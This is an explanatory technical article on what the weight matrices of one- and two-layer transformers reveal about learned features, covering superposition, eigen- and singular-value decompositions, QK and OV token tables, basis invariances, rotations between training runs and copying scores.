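# What the weight matrices of very small transformers reveal about their features

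## Very small transformers, features and matrix decompositions

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, is a neural network that reads a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Everything it learns in training is stored as numbers in its weight matrices. A very small transformer has one or two layers and between a few thousand and a few million of these numbers, few enough that a researcher can multiply the matrices out and inspect the results in full. The question is how much a researcher can tell from those numbers alone about what the model has learned to detect.

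The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network computes its outputs. Reading weights one at a time explains little about an ordinary model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a large fraction of single weights in transformers trained with most weights forced to zero, but it reports no comparable success in dense ones. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) uses a theorem about pruning large transformers with random weights to argue that even a whole matrix can mislead when viewed in isolation. So people who study weights usually multiply several matrices together and then decompose the product.

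### The parts of a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model with a residual width of 256, four attention heads and about 2.9 million parameters.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or single characters from a fixed vocabulary, here of 4,096 entries. The embedding is a matrix with one vector of 256 numbers per token. The model looks up each token's vector and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.

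An attention head moves information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, it computes three shorter vectors, here of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. To get a score, it takes the dot product of one position's query with the key of the same or an earlier position and divides by √64. A softmax then exponentiates each of that query's scores and divides by the sum of the exponentials, giving attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and an output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream at the query's position. The query and key matrices only act as a pair, as do the output and value matrices, so analysts multiply each pair into a single QK matrix and a single OV matrix.

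The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix maps the 256 numbers to 1,024 neurons, a function called ReLU sets every negative value to zero, and a second matrix maps the result back to 256 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream. Finally, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into 4,096 logits, one score for each token that might come next, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

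The embedding and unembedding matrices have 4,096 × 256 parameters each, about 2.1 million together. Attention has four 256 × 256 matrices and the MLP has two 256 × 1,024 matrices, which add 0.79 million. Nearly three quarters of the model's parameters are therefore used to map between tokens and vectors. The model has no bias terms, and it lacks the normalisation layers that most transformers use to rescale the residual stream before each component uses it. As a result, every path through the model that avoids the softmax and the ReLU is exactly a product of matrices.

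Training lowers the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. A model that gave all 4,096 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats. Turner and colleagues' model started slightly worse than that, at 8.93, and finished near 3.33, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 3.6% on the right token. The loss was still falling when training stopped, after one pass over about 98 million tokens.

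### Three senses of "feature"

Researchers use the word "feature" loosely enough to cause trouble. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four kinds of object called features: single neurons, directions in activation space, the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long list), and the nodes of a circuit. Researchers also disagree about what an object must do to count as a feature, and this disagreement matters more to anyone reading weights.

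One sense of "feature" is geometric. Activations are the numbers that a model computes on a particular input, and the 256 activations at one position of the residual stream are a point in a 256-dimensional space. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the individual axes of this space have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for directions, and measure the strength of a feature as the dot product of the activation vector with its direction. Inside the MLP, however, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives a single neuron at least a chance of corresponding to something meaningful.

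Another sense is causal. Suppose the reading along some direction is high whenever the text is inside an open bracket. The model may still not use that direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a probe, a simple classifier fitted to activations, may track a concept that the model never uses. To find out, one can remove the direction and check whether closing brackets become less likely. Under Freiesleben's philosophical definition, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes up, a part of the model represents a concept if it activates along with instances of the concept and if manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field, give much the same definition, a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally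 relevant to it.

"Feature" can also mean a pattern that a person can name. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts, which combines the geometric sense with the nameable one and leaves out cause. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered requiring features to be nameable but decided against it, because a protein-folding model such as AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They also found "any function of the input" too loose, since it would include a blend of cat and car. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Barez and colleagues also allow concepts without a human description, but a few paragraphs later they tie the word "feature" to human-interpretable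 concepts.

For work on weights, the sensible definition keeps the first two senses and leaves the name optional. A feature is then a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in its activations, and uses in its computation. A direction in a weight matrix that lines up with a list of French words has a geometry and a name, but it is only a candidate feature because nobody has yet shown that the model uses it.

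### Three features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network can still store more than two features in one. Their toy model, which is simple enough to work through by hand, multiplies a list of feature strengths x by a matrix W to get a shorter vector h, then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias. Each column of W is the direction assigned to one feature.

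With three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). This example sets b to zero for simplicity. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h is (1, 0) and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is perfect. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, h is (½, √3/2) and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so both features are reconstructed at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the directions cancel, so h is zero and none of the features are recovered. The arrangement therefore works well only when the features are rarely active together.

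This storage of more features than there are dimensions, which makes the features overlap, is called superposition, and the unwanted readings are called interference. The 2022 paper also measures how much of a dimension each feature gets. It divides the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the features onto that direction. For the triangle, this gives each feature 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions available.

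Whether superposition appeared depended on how rare the features were. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the toy model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. On dense data, the model gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Superposition can store more features relative to the number of dimensions in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

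It is less clear how much of this carries over to large language models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis. Its usual symptom is a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which such neurons arise even though the features do not outnumber the neurons. In the 2.9-million-parameter model, though, some token vectors must overlap regardless of training, because 4,096 vectors cannot all be perpendicular in 256 dimensions.

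### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

A small example shows how two standard decompositions of a matrix into directions differ. Let M be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), which sends a vector (x, y) to (3x, 4x + 5y).

An eigenvector of M is a direction that M stretches, shrinks or flips but does not turn. In symbols, Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. M sends (0, 1) to (0, 5) and (1, −2) to (3, −6), so these eigenvectors have eigenvalues 5 and 3. The lines through them are only about 27° apart, so the eigenvectors are not perpendicular.

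The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds perpendicular input directions that M sends to perpendicular output directions. Here M sends the perpendicular inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 9) and (3, −1), which are also perpendicular. M lengthens these inputs by factors of √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, which are the singular values. The right singular vectors are the inputs scaled to length one, and the left singular vectors are the outputs scaled to length one.

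Every matrix has an SVD, but only square matrices can have an eigendecomposition, and some of those have complex eigenvalues or too few eigenvectors. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates the plane by 90°, so it leaves no real direction unchanged and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers i and −i. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has only one eigenvector direction, while a full decomposition needs two. Real symmetric matrices avoid both problems. Their eigenvalues are real, their eigenvectors can always be chosen to be perpendicular, and their singular values are the absolute values of their eigenvalues.

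The equation Mv = λv compares an output with an input, which makes sense only if both are in the same space. The first MLP matrix maps 256 numbers to 1,024, so it has no eigenvectors. Even a square matrix can have inputs and outputs in different spaces, and then its eigenvalues depend on how the outputs are labelled. For example, swapping the two rows of M relabels its outputs. This doesn't change the singular values, because it changes no lengths, but it moves the eigenvalues from 5 and 3 to about 6.36 and −2.36. If the output labels were arbitrary, the minus sign means nothing. An OV matrix has meaningful eigenvalues because it maps the residual stream to itself, and rotating the whole stream doesn't change them. So does a product that runs from tokens to logits, because the same vocabulary labels both its inputs and its outputs.

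Both decompositions write a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, so an analyst can keep the large pieces and drop the rest. A truncated spectral model approximates a component using only its leading eigenvectors or singular vectors. (A matrix's "spectrum" is its set of eigenvalues or singular values.) Keeping the first singular piece of M gives the matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). The squared entries of M add up to 50 and the squared errors of this approximation add up to 5, and no other single piece does better. Truncating by eigenvalue does not guarantee the smallest error. The piece that belongs to eigenvalue 5 is the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (10, 5), and its squared errors add up to 45, only slightly less than the 50 from replacing M with zeros. The error is this large because the angle between the eigenvectors is narrow, a problem that disappears when the matrix is symmetric.

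*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) both truncate small image classifiers in this way. The classifiers' MLPs multiply the outputs of two linear maps instead of using a ReLU. In the second paper, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by around 0.01%. This is good evidence that the classifier could do without the discarded directions, but it does not show whether each remaining direction is a feature on its own.

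Superposition limits how well singular vectors can recover features. For the triangle, W has two equal singular values (both √1.5), so any two perpendicular directions in the plane are a valid pair of singular vectors. Such a pair can include at most one of the three feature directions, because those lie 120° apart.

### Weights, vocabulary and data

The weights determine what a model would output for every possible input, but they do not show which inputs actually occur. Without the vocabulary, they also do not show what the inputs stand for. It therefore matters what information an analyst had besides the matrices.

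From the weights alone, one can compute spectra and the angles between directions, and compare them with those of random matrices. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a strict version of this setting, in which a language model receives a network's weights as text and cannot run the network. This kind of analysis might show that a head acts strongly along ten directions and weakly along the others, but it would not show what those ten directions represent, because the matrices do not record which token each ID refers to.

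Multiplying each head's matrices by the embedding and unembedding relates their directions to tokens. Elhage and colleagues did this in the 2021 paper, producing matrices whose rows and columns both correspond to tokens, and then read off the largest entries. The method is attractive because it doesn't require running any text through the model. Each of these matrices has about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, compared with 16.8 million for a vocabulary of 4,096.

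The names can be wrong, however. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in a model with more than twenty layers whose strongest token weights came from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". None of these tokens activated the feature when the model processed them, but strong input from another feature in an earlier layer did. A one-layer model has no earlier layer to cause this error, but the names can be wrong for other reasons. In Turner and colleagues' model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" is for the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

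To catch an error like that, an analyst has to run the model on text. They can then check whether the two ends of a connection are ever active together and how removing the connection changes the loss. Only this kind of evidence can establish that something is a feature in the causal sense on the text a model actually processes. Gathering it takes a lot of text, and Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens to estimate how much each connection in their tiny model affects its outputs.

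Some methods labeled weight-based also rely on data. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) separates weight-based interpretability from activation-based interpretability, but its examples of work on weights include decompositions fitted using data. The results for the truncated digit classifiers also draw on both sources. The eigenvectors come entirely from the weights, but the 0.01% figure required a set of test images.

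## Which products of weight matrices carry meaning

A single entry of a query or key matrix has no meaning by itself. An attention head uses queries only to compare them with keys, so the query matrix can change a great deal without affecting any score if the key matrix changes to compensate.

### Changes that cancel inside a head

Let Q and K be a head's query and key matrices, and let G be any invertible matrix. Replacing Q with GQ and K with G⁻ᵀK, where G⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of G, does not change the product that determines the attention scores: (GQ)ᵀ(G⁻ᵀK) = QᵀGᵀG⁻ᵀK = QᵀK. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) states this as a lemma and adds that the attention weights are also unchanged, since the softmax receives identical scores.

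For example, suppose Q has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and K has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the residual stream is (1, 1) at the attending position and (2, 1) at the attended position, the query is (3, 1), the key is (2, 3), and their dot product is 9. If G has rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), the new query matrix is the identity, and the new key matrix has rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). The query becomes (1, 1), the key becomes (2, 7), and the dot product is still 9.

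The largest entry of Q was 2, and that entry is now 0. The singular values of Q also changed, from 2.41 and 0.41 to 1 and 1, so decomposing Q would not have helped. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) made the same check numerically with a random G. The QK matrix and its eigenvalues stayed the same up to rounding error (about 10⁻¹⁴), but the lengths of the raw columns changed.

The value and output matrices have the same freedom, because replacing V with HV and O with OH⁻¹ leaves the product OV unchanged. In Turner and colleagues' one-layer model, G and H each have 64 × 64 entries per head. Across four heads, that is 32,768 arbitrary numbers, an eighth of all the attention parameters.

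Once an analyst has formed QᵀK and OV, no redundancy of this kind remains. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that two attention layers compute the same function on every input only if their heads have the same QᵀK and OV matrices, up to the order of the heads. The proof covers attention without a causal mask and requires conditions that randomly initialised weights almost always meet. One condition is that no two heads in a layer share a QᵀK matrix, because two such heads would attend identically and only the sum of their OV matrices would affect the output.

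The choice of G does not change the finished function, but it can affect training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares optimizers on a small matrix-fitting problem, using the same data and the same starting point expressed in different bases. Rotating the basis had no effect on plain gradient descent but changed the solution found by Adam, a common optimizer, by about a third of its size. No basis was systematically better, though, so this result is a poor reason to interpret individual axes.

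### Rotating the whole stream

The QK matrix does not depend on G, but its entries still depend on the axes of the residual stream, which are just as arbitrary. We can rotate these axes using, for example, the matrix R with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), by multiplying every matrix that writes to the stream by R on the left and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the right. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the embedding, all the layers and the output matrix must share one R, because they all use the same stream.

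In the example, the two stream vectors become (−0.2, 1.4) and (0.4, 2.2), and the rows of the QK matrix change from (1, 0) and (3, 1) to (−0.44, −1.92) and (1.08, 2.44). The score is still 9 and both eigenvalues are still 1, but the entry that was zero is now −1.92.

In a model without normalisation layers, such as Turner and colleagues', any invertible matrix T can replace R, with T⁻¹ in the matrices that read from the stream. The OV matrix then becomes T(OV)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The QK matrix becomes T⁻ᵀ(QᵀK)T⁻¹, whose eigenvalues may differ. If T doubles the first axis, the eigenvalues in the example go from 1 and 1 to 0.25 and 1. The singular values of both matrices can also change, as can the angles between directions in the stream. These quantities therefore partly reflect a choice of scale that the model's behaviour does not determine.

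The solution is to multiply the matrices until the rows and columns of the product both have fixed labels, which tokens provide. The embedding E has one column per token, and the unembedding U has one row per token. Where a reading matrix multiplies a writing matrix, the rotations cancel (RᵀR = I), which leaves three tables whose rows and columns are both indexed by tokens.

| Table | Product | An entry relates |
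|---|---|---|
| Bigram table | UE | the current token to the next token |
| QK table | EᵀQᵀKE | the attending token to the attended token |
| OV table | U(OV)E | the attended token to the next token |

Neurons also have fixed labels, because the ReLU means they can't be rotated without changing what the model computes. Multiplying the MLP's input matrix by E gives each token's direct effect on each neuron. Each entry in this product is a virtual weight, which is the direct linear effect of one interpretable unit on another. Virtual weights are not among the stored parameters, so the analyst computes them by multiplying the matrices between the two units.

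### Zero layers and one layer

In the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues showed how such tables add up to a whole model. They started with a transformer with no layers, which looks up a token's vector and sends it to the unembedding. Its logits are the current token's column of UE. Since it has no access to earlier tokens, the best it can do is match how often each token follows the current one. If "Obama" follows "Barack" nine times as often as "Hussein" does, the ideal entries for the two differ by ln 9, or about 2.2.

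With one attention layer and no MLP, the output is still a sum of simple terms once the attention weights are known. Let tⱼ pick out the token at position j, and let Aʰᵢⱼ be the weight with which head h at position i attends to position j. Then

logits at position i = UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ U(OʰVʰ)E tⱼ.

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion, because each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The term UE tᵢ is the direct path, which skips the heads. It no longer has to represent all the bigram statistics, and they found that it tends to represent pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that general grammatical rules do not cover. The other terms each involve three tokens: an earlier one that the head attends to, the current one, and the next one. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it with dots for the gap, as in "keep … in mind".

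This example uses invented numbers to calculate a head's effect on a logit. The context has ten tokens, including one "keep", and the last is "in". After division by √64, the QK table's score for "in" attending to "keep" is 4, and its scores for the other nine tokens are 0. The head's attention to "keep" is therefore e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 0.86. If the OV table's entry for the source token "keep" and the output token "mind" is 3, the head adds 0.86 × 3 = 2.6 to the logit of "mind". This multiplies the odds of "mind" against any token whose logit the head doesn't change by about 13.

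When Elhage and colleagues searched their models' tables for large entries, most of what they found was copying. A typical head raises the probability of whatever token it attends to, and attends only to tokens that could plausibly come next. The copying score, covered in the next section, summarises this tendency. Some copying compensates for the way the tokenizer splits words. " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but "Ralph" without one splits into "R" and "alph". On reading "R", some heads attend back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other entries took outside knowledge to recognise, such as "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in "Knesset".

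These were the largest entries, and several of the displayed examples were chosen because they were interesting. Smaller entries are harder to read. A head may have a zero where one would expect a large weight because another head already has the same effect. Entries in different rows of the QK table are also not comparable because, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains, adding a constant to all of a softmax's inputs doesn't change its output. Adding 7 to every score in the row for "in" would change nothing, so the 4 in the example matters only because the rest of the row is 0. Likewise, adding a constant to every entry in a column of the bigram or OV table doesn't change the output of the final softmax.

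### Errors that the factored form forces

The QK table relates the earlier token to the current one, and the OV table relates the earlier token to the next one. No table in a single head relates all three. Suppose the head from the example also learns "keep … at bay", with a QK entry of 4 for "at" and "keep" and an OV entry of 3 for "keep" and "bay". The head now correctly adds 2.6 to "mind" after "keep … in" and 2.6 to "bay" after "keep … at", but it also adds 2.6 to "bay" after "keep … in" and to "mind" after "keep … at".

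The direct path can make "bay" less likely after "in", but only by the same amount whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could separate the two phrases, but this would use up capacity on them. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type. They had not measured how much the errors increased the loss, but guessed that the trade-off was good for the model overall.

Anyone reading features from the weights would see the unwanted "keep … in bay" in the tables. The model does compute it, but as a side effect of learning two other phrases.

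### What a second layer adds

Heads in the second layer read a residual stream that includes the first layer's outputs. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways a second-layer head can use these outputs: to form its queries (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or its values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves. In V-composition, the two heads together act like an additional "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of their attention patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

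The number of paths grows quickly with depth. With 12 heads per layer, the query side of a second-layer head has 13 sources: the token's own embedding and the 12 first-layer heads. The key side has the same 13, so each head's score is a sum of 13 × 13 = 169 terms. There are also 169 paths to the logits: one direct, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. A third layer would increase the number of paths to the logits to 2,197.

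In the small two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, few of these paths mattered. The important one was K-composition, which produced induction heads. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Potter" and the current token is again "Mrs". A first-layer head that attends to the previous token has already written "the token before this was Mrs" into the stream at "Potter". The induction head's key at "Potter" includes that information, its query at the new "Mrs" matches it, and its OV matrix copies "Potter" into the prediction. This path also has a token table, EᵀQᵀK(OV)E, where the OV matrix comes from the previous-token head. The table should have large positive entries where a token is paired with itself. The induction heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help.

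To find heads that compose, the paper takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of two heads' matrices, divides it by the norms of the separate matrices, and subtracts the value expected from random matrices. The original diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads and no other composition. Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported that a software bug had made the code compute a different quantity. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug did not affect a separate experiment, in which removing the contribution of all virtual heads together had only a small effect on the loss.

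The link between induction heads and previous-token heads also appears in larger models. Li tested three induction heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-410m, and for each one ranked every earlier head by how strongly it fed into the induction head's keys. The known previous-token head ranked first in all six cases, among 60 to 176 candidates.

### Where the tables stop being exact

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of each residual stream vector, divides by its standard deviation, and applies learned scales and offsets. An analyst can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices, because the other steps are fixed operations, while the divisor depends on the text. The division causes little difficulty before the first attention layer if the stream holds no positional information, because the analyst can then normalise each token's vector in advance. After that, each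 normalisation multiplies all the paths through it by a common factor that varies from position to position. The final normalisation therefore changes the size of the logits at a given position but not their order. Elhage and colleagues warn that paths through different sets of layers are no longer easy to compare.

Normalisation also limits the freedom to change axes. RMSNorm, a simpler variant of layer normalisation, divides a vector by its length (up to a constant), and *QuaRot* (2024) explains that a rotation doesn't change that length. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model with layer normalisation must therefore be rewritten into an RMSNorm form before it can be rotated freely.

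Positional encoding mainly affects the QK table. Turner and colleagues' model adds a position vector p to each token vector e, so a score is (eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀQᵀK(eⱼ + pⱼ). This expands into four terms, and the QK table covers only the token-token term, eᵢᵀQᵀKeⱼ. A head that always attends to the previous token might have nothing notable in that table. Elhage and colleagues avoided part of the problem by adding position vectors only to the queries and keys, which keeps those vectors out of the residual stream and so out of the OV table.

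Rotary embedding, now common in large models, instead rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Each distance between two tokens therefore has its own QK table, and the plain product QᵀK gives the correct table only at distance zero. Li found that a rotary head can distinguish "before" from "after" even when QᵀK is symmetric. Rotary embedding also allows fewer choices of G. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that scaling the queries up and the keys down still cancels, but most rotations within the head no longer do. The value and output matrices keep their full freedom under any positional scheme.

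The MLP is the largest obstacle to reading meaning from products of weight matrices. In a one-layer model without normalisation, the tables from tokens to a neuron's input and from its output to the logits are both exact, given the attention weights. But they can't be multiplied together because there is a ReLU between them. If the current token contributes 2 to a neuron and an attended token contributes −3, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs zero. Calculating each token's effect separately and adding the results would wrongly predict an effect on the logits. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of their models, partly because they had had much less success understanding them. They called the omission a major weakness, as MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

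### What stays fixed between training runs

A trained model's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's outputs, and two training runs might produce models that differ by such a rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) tries to align independently trained transformers on roughly this assumption, by applying one rotation to the whole stream and reordering neurons and heads.

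McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested the idea on a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, a stream of width 64, and four heads and 256 ReLU neurons per layer. The model reads sequences of three kinds of bracket and, at every position, outputs the current bracket, how many brackets are open, and whether the sequence is still valid. McCann trained one model fully, then four more that reused its frozen embedding and output matrices, and then five that shared no weights.

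McCann set thresholds in advance for how closely two models had to agree. In behavior, three of the four models with shared matrices matched the original within the limit, and the fourth narrowly missed. The weights did not match, even after he searched for the best alignment over head order, rotations inside each head, neuron order and scale, and a rotation of the stream. The mean squared error in the worst-fitting matrix was still 0.26 to 0.30, against a limit of 0.001. Part of the gap comes from heads that do almost nothing. Two second-layer heads in the original had OV matrices as large as those of active heads, although removing either barely changed the loss, and training does not push such heads to agree across models. But the active parts also differed, and the damage from removing each of ten components correlated between models at only 0.52 to 0.69.

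The evidence for rotation comes from activations. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's stream and applied it to the four models that reused the original's embedding. It worked as well at the embedding as it had on the original, but at every later location it did worse than predicting the average activation. McCann then fitted one rotation per model and location using orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that brings two sets of vectors closest together. With this correction, the autoencoder explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance, almost as much as on the model it was trained on. The results were nearly the same for the models with nothing in common. Nine training runs of Pythia-70m also gave similar results, though with a wider range of 85% to 99%.

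McCann's figures show some real agreement between the features of independently trained transformers after rotation, but well short of what would support the conclusion that the models compute the same function in bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation. Random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94% to 98% on the small model, so a high score after rotation may mean only that the two models' activations have similarly shaped distributions. A more demanding test is whether each autoencoder feature fires on the same inputs in both models. Rotation raised these correlations from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, depending on the location, compared with at least 0.96 within one model. In Pythia they reached only 0.25 to 0.44.

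The evidence that the rotation is random also deserves caution. McCann measures its distance from "no rotation" as the Frobenius norm of R − I. For width d, the squared distance is 2d minus twice the trace of R. A random rotation has a trace near zero, so its distance should be about √(2d), or 11.3 for the small model. He found 9.4 to 10.7. But between two checkpoints of a single run, the fitted rotation at the embedding was 10.4 from the identity, even though the autoencoder already explained at least 90% of the variance without it. This is probably because the embedding site uses few of its 64 dimensions. With nine meaningful tokens and six positional dimensions, the vectors span at most 15, and the data don't constrain the fit in the rest. In Pythia the distance matched the random prediction to 0.1%, and so did the distribution of the rotation's eigenvalues, which is roughly what one would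 expect from starting weights with no preferred direction.

One result does not fit the account that a random rotation separates the models. When McCann trained separate autoencoders on different Pythia runs, their output directions matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. With a random rotation, the best matches between two dictionaries of about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions should be near 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the autoencoder's output side agrees while its input side uses a rotated frame, but both sides use the same stream, so a rotation should affect both. The autoencoders may have started from similar initial values and kept them, which would make their directions alike whatever the models had learned. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, his post about the paper, McCann asks readers to scrutinise the claim of uniform randomness most closely.

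Directions tied to shared matrices did carry over. Adding the original model's "depth" direction to the other models shifted their depth counts about as much as it did in the original, because all of them used the same frozen matrix to read depth. Adding a direction for closing brackets, which no shared matrix fixed, reduced the other models' accuracy at a strength that had no effect on the original. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) also finds that a small subspace, necessary and sufficient for the task, recurs across runs of one-layer transformers trained on the same Markov chain and of two-layer transformers trained on modular addition. In the Markov chain models, the structure of the chain can be recovered from how activations evolve within that subspace.

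A list of 256 numbers therefore specifies the closing-bracket feature only as a direction in one copy of one model, and the same numbers may have no meaning in another training run. Analysts can still compare across runs how the direction relates to things with fixed labels: which tokens write to it, which logits it raises, and what the model gets wrong without it. McCann's post proposes calling two features the same if a rotation matches the models' spaces. This works only if one rotation has to match many features at once, because any single direction can be rotated onto any other. The angles between features must then agree, but in a model without normalisation layers those angles can change without affecting the output.

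## What the eigenvalues of an attention head show

Even in a very small model, a head's OV table can have far too many entries to read. Elhage and colleagues used a single number to assess whether a head copies, meaning that it raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. This copying score is the sum of the table's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. For eigenvalues of 3, 1 and −0.5, it is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. The score is 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative.

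### Why the sign matters

An eigenvector of the OV table is a weighted mix of tokens. When the head attends to that mix, it adds the same mix, multiplied by the eigenvalue, to the logits. For example, a head with a vocabulary of two tokens might have a table with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Each column lists the effects of attending to one token, so attending to a token raises that token's logit by 2 and lowers the other's by 1. The eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, which gives a score of 1.

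The eigenvector (1, −1) contrasts one token with the other. Elhage and colleagues expect most eigenvectors in real models to similarly contrast two groups of tokens, such as singular and plural words. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens in each group raise each other's logits and lower those of the other group. A negative eigenvalue reverses these effects, so attending to a token tends to make it less likely.

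Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and suggest that attending to some tokens changes the logits of others. In the table with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), the first token raises the second's logit, while the second lowers the first's. The eigenvalues i and −i add up to zero, so the score is zero. A well-organised head can also have a low score. For example, a head might raise "Tuesday" when it attends to "Monday", "Wednesday" when it attends to "Tuesday", and so on around the week. Its seven eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle in the complex plane, and they also add up to zero.

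Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute. A head with 64-number value vectors has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, and because AB always has the same non-zero eigenvalues as BA, an analyst can replace the full table U(OV)E with the 64 × 64 matrix VEUO. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 had clearly positive scores, which agreed with their manual inspection of the tables. Random weights would give roughly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

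### Tables that score 1 without copying

The table with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, so its score is also 1. But when the head attends fully to the second token, it raises that token's logit by 1 and the first token's by 10, which multiplies the odds of the first token against the second by e⁹, or about 8,100. Replacing the 10 with any other number would not change the eigenvalues.

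Eigenvalues mainly describe what happens when a matrix is applied many times, but a head applies its OV matrix only once. This difference hardly matters if the eigenvectors are perpendicular, but it can be very large otherwise. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) shows this for attention patterns in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. Estimates based on eigenvalues were seven to eleven orders of magnitude too low for how much of the differences between positions would survive repeated averaging across layers.

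Elhage and colleagues note that a table with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. For example, the table with rows (4, 6) and (−1, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the second token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the first's by 6. They consider a positive score strong evidence of copying "on average", but not "dispositive proof".

The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry of the OV table is a token's effect on its own logit. A positive score therefore guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average. This average gives rare tokens as much weight as common ones like "the". Elhage and colleagues considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other logit. The count would have revealed the problem in the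 table with the 10, because the second token there does not raise its own logit the most.

The score also depends on a part of the table that doesn't affect predictions, because adding a constant to a whole column changes the eigenvalues but not the output of the final softmax. Subtracting each column's mean from the table with the 10 gives the rows (0.5, 4.5) and (−0.5, −4.5), whose eigenvalues are −4 and 0. The score changes from 1 to −1, although the head's predictions stay the same. Analysts can remove this ambiguity by always centring the columns first, and here the centred score is more sensible.

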